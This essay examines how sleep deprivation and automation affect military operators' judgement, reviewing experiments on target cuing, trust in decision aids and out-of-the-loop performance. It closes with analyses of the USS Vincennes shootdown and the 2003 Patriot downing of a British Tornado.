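Sleepiness depends mainly on how long people have been awake and on their body clock. The pressure to sleep grows with every waking hour. The body clock, a cycle of roughly 24 hours, raises alertness during the day and lowers it at night, with the low point around dawn. A commander who got up at dawn yesterday and is still working at four in the morning is affected by both, and the combination is worse than either alone. *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, a NASA-funded study by Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, cites a pooled analysis of earlier experiments in which sleep loss harmed performance about three times as much during the body's night as during its day.

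Sleep loss makes attention fail intermittently. In the standard test, a person presses a button each time a signal appears, at unpredictable intervals. Kayser, Puig and Estepp (2022), in *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation*, report that tired people react more slowly overall and have more lapses, in which they respond very late or not at all. Many researchers have repeated both results. *Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance during a Change Signal Task* describes the same instability on a harder task, where response times became more variable and the error rate on one kind of trial roughly doubled. Much of the danger therefore doesn't show up in average response time. An operator who drifts off for five seconds loses nothing if the map changes every ten minutes, but will miss a vehicle that is visible between two stands of trees for only those five seconds.

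Kayser and colleagues report that after several days of short sleep, people can perform as badly as after one or two nights with no sleep. The effects of short nights are harder to notice, because after the first few days people say they feel only slightly sleepier while their test results keep getting worse. Recovery from a run of short nights also takes several nights, whereas one good night largely restores someone who has missed a single night's sleep.

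US Navy personnel in Afghanistan reported sleeping an average of 5.9 hours a day and said they needed 6.8 to feel rested, according to *Sleep and PTSD in the Military Forces*. Those who slept less were more likely to say they had caused an accident or made an error that affected the mission, though they may also have had harder jobs. Sleep can be even shorter during field exercises. *Characterising Psycho-Physiological Responses and Relationships during a Military Field Training Exercise* recorded 3.6 hours a night during an exercise that included one night with no chance to sleep.

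American troops are short of sleep at home, too. Theresa Santo, a Pentagon official, said in June 2026 that most troops report sleeping six hours a night or less and compared the effect to being legally drunk, according to Uniformed Services University's *At Sleep and Fatigue Management Summit, Military Experts Call Healthy Sleep a Readiness Issue* (2026).

### What sleep loss does to decisions

Sleep loss harms some kinds of thinking more than others. *The Impact of Sleep Deprivation on Decision Making* (Harrison and Horne, 2000) reviews the experiments and finds that people who have briefly gone without sleep still do well on complex tasks with clear rules, apparently because the tasks interest them and they try harder. They do worse at dealing with unexpected events, revising plans and communicating. The commander at the bridge has to do all three when a second drone reports trucks.

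*Feedback Blunting* (2015), by Paul Whitney, John Hinson and colleagues at Washington State University, tested how well people revise what they have learned. The researchers kept 26 adults in a laboratory for six days, and 13 of them stayed awake for 62 hours. Each person saw a series of numbers and had less than a second to respond to each one or leave it alone. Responding to some numbers earned pretend money and responding to others lost it, and people had to learn which were which from the results. Then, without warning, the researchers swapped the two sets. According to Ferguson's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, the university's own account, rested people caught on within 8 to 16 numbers, while the sleepless group had almost no success even after 40.

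Lapses of attention could not account for this, and the sleepless volunteers did about as well as the others on a separate memory test. However, skin normally reacts when a person wins or loses, and theirs reacted less. The researchers concluded that a tired person may notice an error without it much affecting the next choice. A commander who no longer responds to feedback would seem to follow Clausewitz's rule about first opinions, and his staff might not be able to tell that he had not weighed the new report.

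Few officers stay awake for 62 hours, and few headquarters decisions take less than a second, so the size of this effect may not carry over to headquarters. But milder sleep loss may cause a smaller version of it. *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* reports that people made poorer use of bad results after only eight hours of sleep deprivation.

Todd Maddox and David Schnyer, psychologists at the University of Texas, studied snap judgements by having 49 West Point cadets sort items into categories by feel rather than by a stated rule. The cadets did the task twice, 24 hours apart, and 21 of them got no sleep in between. UT News' *Sleep Deprivation Negatively Affects Split-Second Decision Making, Study Shows* reports that the 28 rested cadets improved from 74% correct to 78.3%, while the sleepless ones fell from 73.1% to 70.7%. The gap between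 the groups grew by 6.7 points. Only 2.4 of those came from the sleepless cadets getting worse. The other 4.3 came from the rested cadets improving, perhaps because people consolidate new skills in their sleep.

Accuracy fell most among cadets who switched from gut feeling to an explicit rule. This need not conflict with Harrison and Horne's finding that tired people handle rule-based tasks well, because following a good rule is different from inventing a simple rule for a problem that no simple rule solves, such as telling friendly trucks from enemy ones by the way they drive.

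*The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers*, a literature review, describes a test closer to combat. Fifteen soldiers had to tell friend from foe in a mentally demanding shooting task. They made more errors after one night of two hours' sleep, but their accuracy at hitting enemies did not measurably change even after two such nights. Fifteen people are too few to rule out a small decline in marksmanship, but the result suggests that tired soldiers may shoot about as accurately as before while choosing their targets less well.

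### Naval operators with imperfect cues

None of these experiments involved a machine that gives advice. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, recruited 41 military personnel trained to search sonar images of the seabed for threats. They analysed data from the 36 they could confirm had stayed awake throughout.

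The operators scrolled through real sonar scans to which the researchers had added ten artificial targets, including five of the type that mattered most. In three of the four sessions, software circled possible targets of that type, and the operator accepted or rejected each circle. The software missed some targets and circled some harmless objects. Its exact error rates are secret, but they resemble those of equipment in service. Operators also rated their confidence in each object they marked, from 1 to 5. On real missions, these ratings help the navy decide what to send to confirm or neutralise a threat.

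Sessions began at seven in the morning, six in the evening, half past midnight and seven the next morning, and the researchers forbade naps and caffeine. Each operator worked without cues in one of the two daytime sessions and with them in the other three. The researchers estimated alertness from wristband data on a 100-point scale, where scores below 70 indicate a high risk from fatigue. Scores averaged 83 and 87 before the daytime sessions, 69 after midnight and 58 on the second morning. The two seven o'clock scores come from the same point of the body clock, so the 25-point difference reflects the extra day awake.

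| | Alert, no cues | Alert, with cues | After midnight, with cues | Second morning, with cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets found | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Length of session | 89 minutes | 103 minutes | 84 minutes | 73 minutes |
| Match between confidence and accuracy (0.5 is chance) | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Trust in the cues, from 1 to 7 | – | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |
| False cues accepted | – | 27% | 21% | 23% |

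The match between confidence and accuracy is scored as the chance that an operator gave a random one of his correct finds a higher confidence rating than a random one of his false alarms, counting a tie as half. By the second morning, this had fallen from about 75% to 70% because operators had become more confident in their false alarms. They made no more mistakes than before, but their average confidence in false alarms rose from 2.11 to 2.46, while their confidence in correct finds stayed at about 3.6.

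Operators trusted the cues less on the second morning, but they accepted and rejected them at roughly the same rates. This is consistent with Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance.

The experiment cannot show whether the software protected tired operators, because nobody searched without cues while tired. Alert operators got no measurable benefit from the cues, finding 79.4% of the main targets with them and 78.7% without. In an earlier experiment, Smith and colleagues found that operators short of sleep kept up their performance on this task without cues, so they attribute the tired operators' results to expertise and practice. By the second morning each operator was doing the search for the fourth time, so practice increased along with fatigue and may have hidden its effect. Practice could also explain the shorter sessions, though operators may have been hurrying to get to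 bed.

Practice could also explain the result on trust, because operators had seen more false circles by the last session. Smith and colleagues lean towards fatigue as the cause, partly because operators did not rate themselves more familiar with the cues. That is weak evidence, since a familiarity rating does not measure how many false circles a person remembers.

The experiment could also have missed a modest decline in detection. Each operator had five main targets, making 180 per session, so a drop from 80% to 75% would mean nine more missed threats. The researchers' analysis favoured no change by about eleven to one, but individual hit rates varied widely, and nine missed threats would matter a great deal to a fleet.

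### Students with two kinds of aid

In an experiment at the Berlin Institute of Technology, published in 2011, 32 engineering students ran a simulated life-support system while tired, both with and without a machine's help. When something broke, an alarm went off, and the student had to find the cause and order the right repair. Half the students had an aid that only named the fault, while the other half had one that also carried out the necessary steps once the student confirmed them.

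Each student worked one session during the day and another between four and eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. Each session had five 40-minute blocks, and the aid was available in the middle three.

With either aid, students diagnosed more than 98% of faults correctly at the first attempt, by day and by night. Without an aid, they got 92% right in the first block and 96% in the last. Students with the more automated aid also worked as fast at night as by day, while those with the simpler aid were slower at first and then caught up. But when the aids were removed in the last block, students who had used the more automated aid took considerably longer to identify faults at night than by day, and the others showed no such gap.

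Tired students checked the aid more than rested ones did. At night, students looked at 97% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis and took 22.7 seconds to do it, compared with 92% and 19.6 seconds by day. The researchers had warned them that the aid was not perfect, and it gave its only wrong diagnosis near the end of the second session. Seven of the 16 students who saw it by day accepted it, compared with one of the 16 who saw it at night.

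If tiredness made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The result is fragile because each student faced only one wrong diagnosis. If two more of the tired students had accepted it, chance would produce a gap as large as the resulting one about 25% of the time. The records of what students checked make the result more convincing. Among students who faced the error during the day, those who accepted it had looked at an average of 62% of the relevant readings, while those who caught it had looked at all of them.

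The extra care at night took more effort, by the students' own reports, and slowed them at a side task in which they had to confirm a communications link whenever an icon appeared. They kept up with another side task, recording carbon dioxide levels every minute. In a brigade headquarters, the slower task might be answering a radio call from the lost convoy.

### Why the two experiments disagree about judgement

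Both experiments suggest that people can keep up their main task through one night without sleep. The findings on judgement seem to conflict, since the sonar operators became worse at knowing when they were right and the students became better at catching the machine's error. This is partly because Smith and colleagues used ratings to assess judgement, while the Berlin team recorded what students looked at and accepted. The participants' actions were more alike across the two experiments, as tired sonar operators accepted no more false cues than alert ones did.

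The tasks also differed in what people could check. A Berlin student who doubted a diagnosis could open a gauge and see whether the reading fitted, but a sonar operator who doubted a circle could mostly just look longer at the same image, so extra effort helped him less. If this explains the difference, tired reviewers should do better when a system gives them independent evidence, though neither experiment tested that.

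Skill matters as well, because checking a machine helps only if the person can work out what the readings mean. Clegg and colleagues ran the same life-support simulation at five in the morning and five in the afternoon, without keeping anyone up beforehand. The morning group checked the system more often and examined more evidence when the aid first gave wrong advice. But only about 17% of the repairs people ordered at that point were correct, with no significant difference between the groups. These volunteers had trained for about 40 minutes, compared with four hours and a practical test in Berlin.

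A small US Army experiment fits the Berlin result. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) had 22 drone operators search for vehicles in a simulator after a duty day of more than 12 hours. Their software aid was right 90% of the time for half of them and 70% for the rest. The most tired operators trusted the accurate version more, and the poor version less, than fresher operators did. But the 22 people were split by software version and three levels of tiredness, so the groups averaged fewer than four people, and the standard trust questionnaires showed no difference between the versions.

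### When watching is what tires people

Students in Berlin were busy, with at least six faults in each 40-minute block, but much of supervising a machine is waiting. Even after a good night's sleep, having too little to do can cause a tiredness that researchers call passive fatigue.

Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues, in *Asleep behind the automated wheel*, found that people in a driving simulator tired sooner when the car drove itself. Of the 60 participants, some drove manually and others sat in the automated car. Half had slept normally, while the rest had slept just under five hours and came to the simulator late in the evening. Trained observers judged fatigue from their faces. Among those short of sleep, half reached an intermediate level of fatigue after about 25 minutes in the automated car, compared with about 40 minutes of manual driving. Rested people reached that level after about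 35 minutes on average in the automated car, but never got beyond light fatigue when driving manually. Several people in the automated car fell asleep.

When the car asked them to take over, sleep-deprived people took 3.2 seconds to switch off the automation and rested people took 2.4 seconds, but the difference may be due to chance. The participants had nothing else to do and faced no risk of a real crash, so these times are a poor guide to how quickly a drone crew would respond. The experiment does show that automation can make people drowsy even if they were alert when they started.

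Drone supervision can have a similar effect. Wohleber and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, had 131 students supervise four simulated drones for two hours with a deliberately light workload. In the harder of two surveillance tasks, software marked enemy tanks in a picture and recommended whether to authorise a strike. The student had 20 seconds to confirm or overrule it. Students' accuracy on this task fell over time, especially when the software was right 60% of the time instead of 87%. Their sense of engagement also fell, according to *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance*, an earlier report on the same experiment.

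The bored students agreed with the software less as the two hours went on, though boredom might have led them to approve everything. Overruling software helps only when its recommendation is wrong. If a student overruled a random one in ten recommendations from software that is right 87% of the time, accuracy would drop to about 80%.

Clegg and colleagues' NASA-funded work suggests what tired people neglect. In another simulation, their volunteers had to keep a moving target centred, manage fuel, answer radio calls and watch for warning signals. They did almost everything about as well at five in the morning as at five in the afternoon, but they noticed a red warning light 64% of the time in the morning and 85% in the afternoon. The difference appeared only when the target was difficult to track. People in an earlier study had rated watching for such signals as boring and unimportant, so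 the volunteers probably gave it whatever attention was left over.

In the life-support simulation, where a conspicuous alarm signalled each fault, people responded equally fast at both times of day. Designers can therefore protect a tired crew by attaching an alarm to anything it must not miss. They cannot do this for every signal, because a crew that hears alarms all night will start to ignore them.

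### Whether the extra care would last

Tired students in Berlin may have checked the aid more because they knew they were tired and tried to make up for it. If so, the extra checking depended on their feeling tired, and after several short nights people stop noticing how much worse they are getting. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* cites experiments that link prolonged short sleep to greater risk-taking and heavier use of mental shortcuts. Accepting whatever the machine recommends is one such shortcut. A student can also make a special effort for one night, knowing he will sleep the next day, but a soldier in the second week of a battle doesn't know when he will sleep.

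Danger could make people better or worse at supervising machines. It keeps them awake and gives them a strong reason to check, but it also takes up attention. In Wohleber and colleagues' simulation, students who felt more distressed did worse when the task was demanding. But the students weren't in physical danger, and no ethics board would allow an experiment that put them under fire, so evidence about danger will have to come mostly from exercises and from investigations after real mistakes.

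Monotony seems the most likely thing to make people check a machine less carefully. The students in Berlin dealt with a fault about every seven minutes, so checking remained part of the job. On a watch where the machine is right for six hours in a row, every check seems unnecessary afterwards. Even in Berlin, the rested students who later accepted the wrong diagnosis had been checking less and less as the session continued.

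### Duty limits, confidence ratings and lost automation

Limits on shift length miss much of the risk. An officer who gets up at 7 a.m. and works from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. has done an ordinary eight-hour shift, but by the end she has been awake for 23 hours and her body clock is near its lowest point. A better limit would account for hours awake, the time of day and how much she slept over the past week. Someone would also have to enforce it. GAO's *Military Readiness*, a 2024 report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the Pentagon had issued guidance on fatigue without identifying an official or office to oversee it. The Washington Times (2024) reported that one drone operator told the auditors about almost hitting another aircraft because of mental fatigue.

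Commanders will break any such limit in a crisis, and must then decide what to do with people who have exceeded it. The experiments suggest keeping those people on active tasks where they can check the machine against other evidence, and having whoever slept most recently watch the screens where little happens. A short sleep also helps, but Schlitter, Beauchamps and colleagues (2026) found in *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation* that it only partly restores decision-making.

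Time spent watching a quiet screen should have its own limit. If drowsiness can set in after half an hour, two people could swap between watching and busier work every 30 minutes. A two-minute briefing at each swap would take up about 7% of the time. Devices that detect fatigue from the eyes or pulse might show when to swap sooner.

A tired operator's confidence rating should count for less than a rested one's. Suppose an operator who reports "very likely armour" is right 85% of the time when rested and 75% when tired. A commander who needs a probability above 80% before firing should act on the report only if the operator is rested, but the wording is the same either way. A headquarters could record how long the operator has been awake, or ask a rested colleague to rate the image without seeing the first rating. Smith and colleagues suggest showing operators the software's confidence in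 each cue. This would help if the software's confidence falls when its accuracy does, for instance in mist.

Tired crews also need protection against suddenly losing their automation. Vogelpohl and colleagues suggest that regular periods of manual driving could keep people alert, although they did not test this. Periods of manual work might likewise help a headquarters staff stay in practice. Designers must also decide how much of the task to automate. The Berlin results suggest that, compared with a less automated aid, a more automated one helps more while it works but leaves people worse off once it is gone.

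In a hypothetical case, a tired crew with a highly automated aid deals with a problem in 40 seconds, or in 100 seconds if the aid has failed. With a simpler aid, the times are 50 and 70 seconds. If the aid fails on a fraction q of problems, the average times are 40 + 60q and 50 + 20q, so the more automated aid is faster on average only if q is below one quarter. But if any delay beyond 90 seconds is fatal, the average is the wrong measure, and the simpler aid is safer even when failures are rare.

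## Can people stay aware and trust a machine as far as it deserves?

A crew struggles when it loses a highly automated aid, partly because it stopped keeping up with the situation while the aid was working. Suppose software flies the drone over the bridge road, labels the vehicles and plots them on the map, and then crashes. The operator has to take over the flying and work out where the drone is, which stretches of road it has searched and why the map shows armour. Researchers call this being out of the loop, and it happens to rested people as well as tired ones.

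How closely he was following beforehand depended partly on how much he trusted the software. He spent the night redoing its work if he trusted it too little, or probably missed some of its mistakes if he trusted it too much.

### Why watching teaches less than doing

People who do a task themselves have to plan it, choose between options and deal with the results. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) point out in their research review, *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, that people who supervise a machine mostly compare readings with expected values. An operator who steers a drone round a hill knows that the hill hides part of the road because he had to think about it. If software steers, he sees the same video but has no reason to think about the hidden part. The review cites an experiment in which air traffic controllers who only watched recorded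 traffic were poor at detecting aircraft on conflicting courses.

Supervisors also get less feedback. Ice on the wings changes how an aircraft handles. A pilot can feel this through the controls, but an autopilot may correct for it without the pilot noticing. Feedback helps only people who act on it, however. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment in which pilots dealt with ice in flight. One aid named the type of icing, and another also recommended what to do. Both helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The aid that made recommendations did more harm.

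The effects of lost practice take longer to appear. An operator who rarely flies by hand gets worse at it and may not find out until the software fails. Most experiments last only a few hours, so they cannot measure this decline.

People also pay less attention to a machine that usually works. In a 1993 experiment that Gouraud and colleagues describe, volunteers in a flight simulator detected more than 70% of engine faults when they watched the gauges without help. They detected far fewer when automation watched the gauges while they steered and managed the fuel. The decline disappeared when supervising the automation was their only task. This suggests that the busy volunteers had moved their attention to the jobs the machine wasn't doing, which is usually sensible.

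Giving supervisors less to do is only a partial remedy, because their minds wander. In another experiment, researchers interrupted pilots during a simulated approach to ask what they were thinking about. When the automation did more and the pilots did not need to interact with it, they thought more often about unrelated matters instead of planning the rest of the flight.

### Easier routine work, harder recovery

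In 1995 Endsley and Kiris tested how people cope when automation fails. An expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, either helped people make navigation decisions or made the decisions for them. When the system failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide. Those who had kept more control over the decisions had also stayed more aware. Endsley and Kiris thought the switch from active to passive processing was the most likely cause of the lost awareness.

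In 2014, researchers published a meta-analysis of 18 such experiments. For each experiment, they ranked the systems from least to most automated, ranked people's results, and calculated how well the two orders agreed. A score of 1 means every increase in automation raised the result, and −1 means every increase lowered it.

| Measure | Experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
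| Main task by hand after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to improve performance and reduce workload in routine work, but to worsen recovery from failure. The researchers called this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees have farther to fall. The scores reflect only the direction of an effect, so a small difference counts as much as a large one if both are statistically significant.

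The damage seemed greatest when automation selected actions as well as analysing information, for example by choosing which vehicles to fire at as well as labelling them. Among the six experiments that compared the two kinds of system, the score for recovery was −0.90. Only two of the six seem to have tested recovery after a complete failure, so this figure is weaker than it looks. Both came from the Berlin Institute of Technology and used the same simulated life-support system, and one was the experiment with students who had been awake all night.

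In a study by Manzey and colleagues, 56 engineering students dealt with faults by hand or with one of three automated aids. Students who had used the most automated aid had trouble going back to manual work, but complacency and automation bias appeared to a similar extent with all three aids. Automating less may therefore help a crew recover from a failure it has noticed without making the crew more likely to notice one.

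A second experiment indicated that people follow an aid's wrong advice for several reasons. Some never look at the readings that would contradict it. Others see the contradiction but decide to trust the aid anyway. A few look at the contradictory reading without taking it in. If an army logged which screens its officers opened, it would identify only the first group.

Researchers still disagree about how far these findings apply outside the laboratory. In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students, who lacked years of practice. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of industrial process control, say such models have been of little use in predicting how operators perform. They later published an experiment in which a higher degree of automation brought no such trade-off. Wickens, Manzey and others replied in 2020 that the experiment had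 not measured routine performance and so could not properly test for a trade-off.

Results from partly automated cars are also mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some studies found drivers looked away from the road much more while the automation was on, but that studies disagree about its effect on workload. The trade-off exists in simple tasks with novices, but nobody has shown how large it is for an experienced headquarters staff.

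### What aviators said and what they did

A US Army experiment suggests that trust questionnaires would not predict which crews will rely too much on a new system. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 Army aviators track a target, manage resources, handle communications and watch for system faults, all at once in a simulator. The aviators had flown about 2,200 hours on average.

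Automation could take over any of the four jobs. The aviators could switch it on themselves or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance on a job dropped too low. Each aviator did four sessions of about five minutes, two with automation that was 70% accurate and two with 90% accurate automation. They rated their general trust in automation beforehand and their trust in this system after each session.

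Aviators with more general trust also gave this system higher ratings, but neither rating predicted how much they used it. The type of job did predict use. On their own initiative, aviators handed over resource management in 59 of 68 sessions and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and fault-watching in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they were busier, with an average workload rating of 20.8 when they accepted and 15.9 when they did not.

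The automation was worth using. Aviators scored about one point higher on the task for each additional 10% of the time it was on. It did not make the work feel lighter, though, perhaps because they were monitoring it.

The result on workload is firmer than the result on trust. Each aviator rated general trust only once, and with 17 people, only a strong correlation, of roughly 0.5 or more, would usually be distinguishable from chance, so the study could easily have missed a weaker link between trust and use. The prompts also appeared only when an aviator was already falling behind, so accepting one may have been a sensible response. The researchers would have had to include some bad prompts to find out whether busy people accept them as readily as good ones.

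The aviators used the automation about equally at 70% and 90% accuracy. This could be what Lee and See call poor resolution. But help that is right 70% of the time may be well worth having for someone with four jobs to do, and Ranes and colleagues suggest the aviators considered both versions good enough.

They also had little time to learn the difference. Over ten decisions, a machine that is right 70% of the time has a 15% chance of making at most one mistake, and a machine that is right 90% of the time has a 26% chance of making at least two. A user who sees only ten decisions from each could therefore mistake the worse machine for the better one.

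If the workload result carries over to a headquarters, officers will accept the most prompts in the busiest hours of a battle, when they have the least time to check them. Their questionnaire answers would not predict this.

### How one bad drone affects the others

Very reliable machines are even harder to judge from experience. A machine that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of making 100 decisions without a mistake, so after 100 decisions many users will have seen only successes. A failure may then abruptly lower their trust. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that an aid's failures affected people more strongly than its successes did.

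Distrust can also spread from one machine to others. In *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016), people supervised four simulated drones whose software labelled targets as friendly or hostile. When one drone made mistakes and people could see how the drones were performing, they also rated the other three, which were never wrong, as less trustworthy. They spent longer verifying images too, but made more mistakes themselves.

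The extra checking can take up most of an operator's time. If each of four drones labels 30 objects an hour and a check takes 20 seconds, checking only the bad drone's labels takes 10 minutes of every hour, while checking all four drones' labels takes 40.

When one drone fails, the operator is sometimes right to trust the others less. If all four drones run the same software and the fault is in the software, the first failure is a fair warning about the other three, but a cracked lens on one drone is no reason to doubt the rest. The operator can respond sensibly only if he knows which fault occurred, and the two may look identical from his seat.

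### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

Training might teach people to trust a machine as much as it deserves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under. The comparison group came from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries.

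Each person judged from the wings and tail whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. They had seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they then received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. Whatever the description, they randomly chose the rounds in which the advice was wrong.

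In the easier rounds with AI advice, members of the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of trials and cadets in 3.9%. Those percentages include trials where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the public followed it about 18% of the time and cadets about 8%, according to the researchers' statistical model.

Cadets also paid attention to the adviser's description. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the public's rates were almost equal, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets' behaviour looks like better resolution but did not reflect a real difference in accuracy.

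It is hard to say how much of the gap comes from military training. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the public in 2022, and the cadets took the test in May 2025. Identifying aircraft takes no knowledge of technology, so Kahn and colleagues argue that the difference in dates matters little. But people's reactions to AI advice may well have changed after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The cadets were also American, while the public came from nine countries.

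The difference in skill is a bigger problem. In practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is close to guessing when there are only two possible answers. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart cannot check the advice, so it is quite reasonable for them to follow a well-tested adviser. Cadets still made fewer of these errors after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but with only five practice rounds, those scores are a rough measure of skill.

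Cadets and the public seemed about equally prone to algorithm aversion, rejecting correct advice in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. These figures are probably too high, because they seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Anyone who was right, heard the AI agree and kept their answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues say they looked at advice that contradicted the first answer. But 702 people doing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four of nine conditions, should produce only about 1,560 trials with AI advice in total, and the comparison contains 1,592.

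Nobody in either group was tired or in danger, and the cadets' reward was 0.1% of their course marks. The experiment also did not test whether people would miss an aircraft because the software failed to flag it, which is the other form of automation bias.

In the full nine-country experiment, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little more experience relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most experienced. If the same is true of soldiers, a short introductory course on AI could make them worse at using it.

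### Accurate data and false reports on USS *Vincennes*

Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes* shootdown as an example of harm caused by algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The Department of Defense's official inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), contradicts them. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the inquiry that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". An operator had labelled the aircraft "unknown-assumed enemy".

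Aegis correctly recorded the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a type of identification code that both civil and military aircraft use. The captain, Will Rogers, received two false reports instead.

The first was that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. An operator had briefly seen a military code that Iranian F-14s used. The inquiry found that he had left his equipment set to listen near Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by airliners and the military, for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away from the airfield. He had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis never linked the code to the airliner, but the operator announced a possible F-14 and most of his colleagues accepted it.

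The second false report came in the last minute, when another operator said the aircraft was descending towards the ship. His console would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed the report on without looking at his own console. He testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", meaning people he knew to be reliable.

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats with one of his guns jammed, while the ship heeled over in a hard turn at 30 knots. The large screens in front of him could not show altitude. One officer stood up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. All of the roughly 290 people on board the airliner died.

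A Navy medical team suggested that the operator who reported the descent had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected. This is the scenario fulfilment that Arkin hopes robots would avoid. The inquiry also raised the possibility that the operator read out the decreasing distance and others mistook it for altitude.

A later account, posted in Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, blames the ship's computer, which it says had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one, 4474, to an American jet descending far away. When Rogers asked about 4474, he got accurate data for the jet instead of the airliner. The inquiry's timeline partly fits this account, since it shows an operator calling up 4474 in the last minutes and getting an aircraft 110 nautical miles away at 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the airliner doing about 445 knots, when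 its real speed was about 380.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal, while Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. The Department of Defense inquiry concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's own data.

### A wrong label and a trusting Patriot crew

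The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, failed in nearly the opposite way during the invasion of Iraq. Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew. Britain's Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in 2004.

The Patriot's computer had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been much narrower, to match what Iraq might fire. The battery's crew sent the aircraft an electronic request for identification and got no answer, most likely because the Tornado's equipment had lost power.

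The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had little practice at recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider air picture that might have shown them a friendly aircraft coming home. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

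On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the system had misidentified only one sortie in a thousand as a missile, operators would have seen 41 false missile symbols and nine real ones, so less than a fifth of the symbols would have been correct.

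| | *Vincennes*, 1988 | Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine provided | Correct altitude, but no aircraft type | A wrong classification |
| What the crew relied on | Colleagues' reports of a descending F-14 | The classification, and the lack of an answer from the aircraft |
| Time to decide | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | About 1 minute |
| What could have exposed the error | The altitude on the air-threat officer's console | The wider air picture, which the battery lacked |

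### Why more trust or less would not fix both

Neither an order to trust the machine less nor an order to trust it more suits both cases. Less trust might have saved the Tornado, but on the *Vincennes* an order to that effect would have given officers another reason to ignore the altitude on their consoles. An order to trust the machine more could have saved the airliner, but the Patriot crew already trusted theirs too much. Neither order fully suits even the *Vincennes* case, because the crew trusted the readout with the F-14 code too much and the altitude readout too little.

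A moderate level of trust doesn't solve the problem either. Take the labelling software that is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 60% in mist, and suppose that half the nights are misty. An officer who uses other sources is right 80% of the time in any weather:

| The officer's rule | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Always follow the software | 77.5% |
| Never follow it | 80% |
| Follow it half the time, at random | about 79% |
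| Follow it in clear weather and use other sources in mist | 87.5% |

Only the last rule does much better than ignoring the software. To apply it, the officer has to know that there is mist on the road and that mist affects the software. The crews in both accidents lacked this kind of knowledge. The operator on the *Vincennes* did not realise that his equipment was still picking up signals from the airfield, and the Patriot crew did not know how easily a friendly jet could match the computer's description of a missile.

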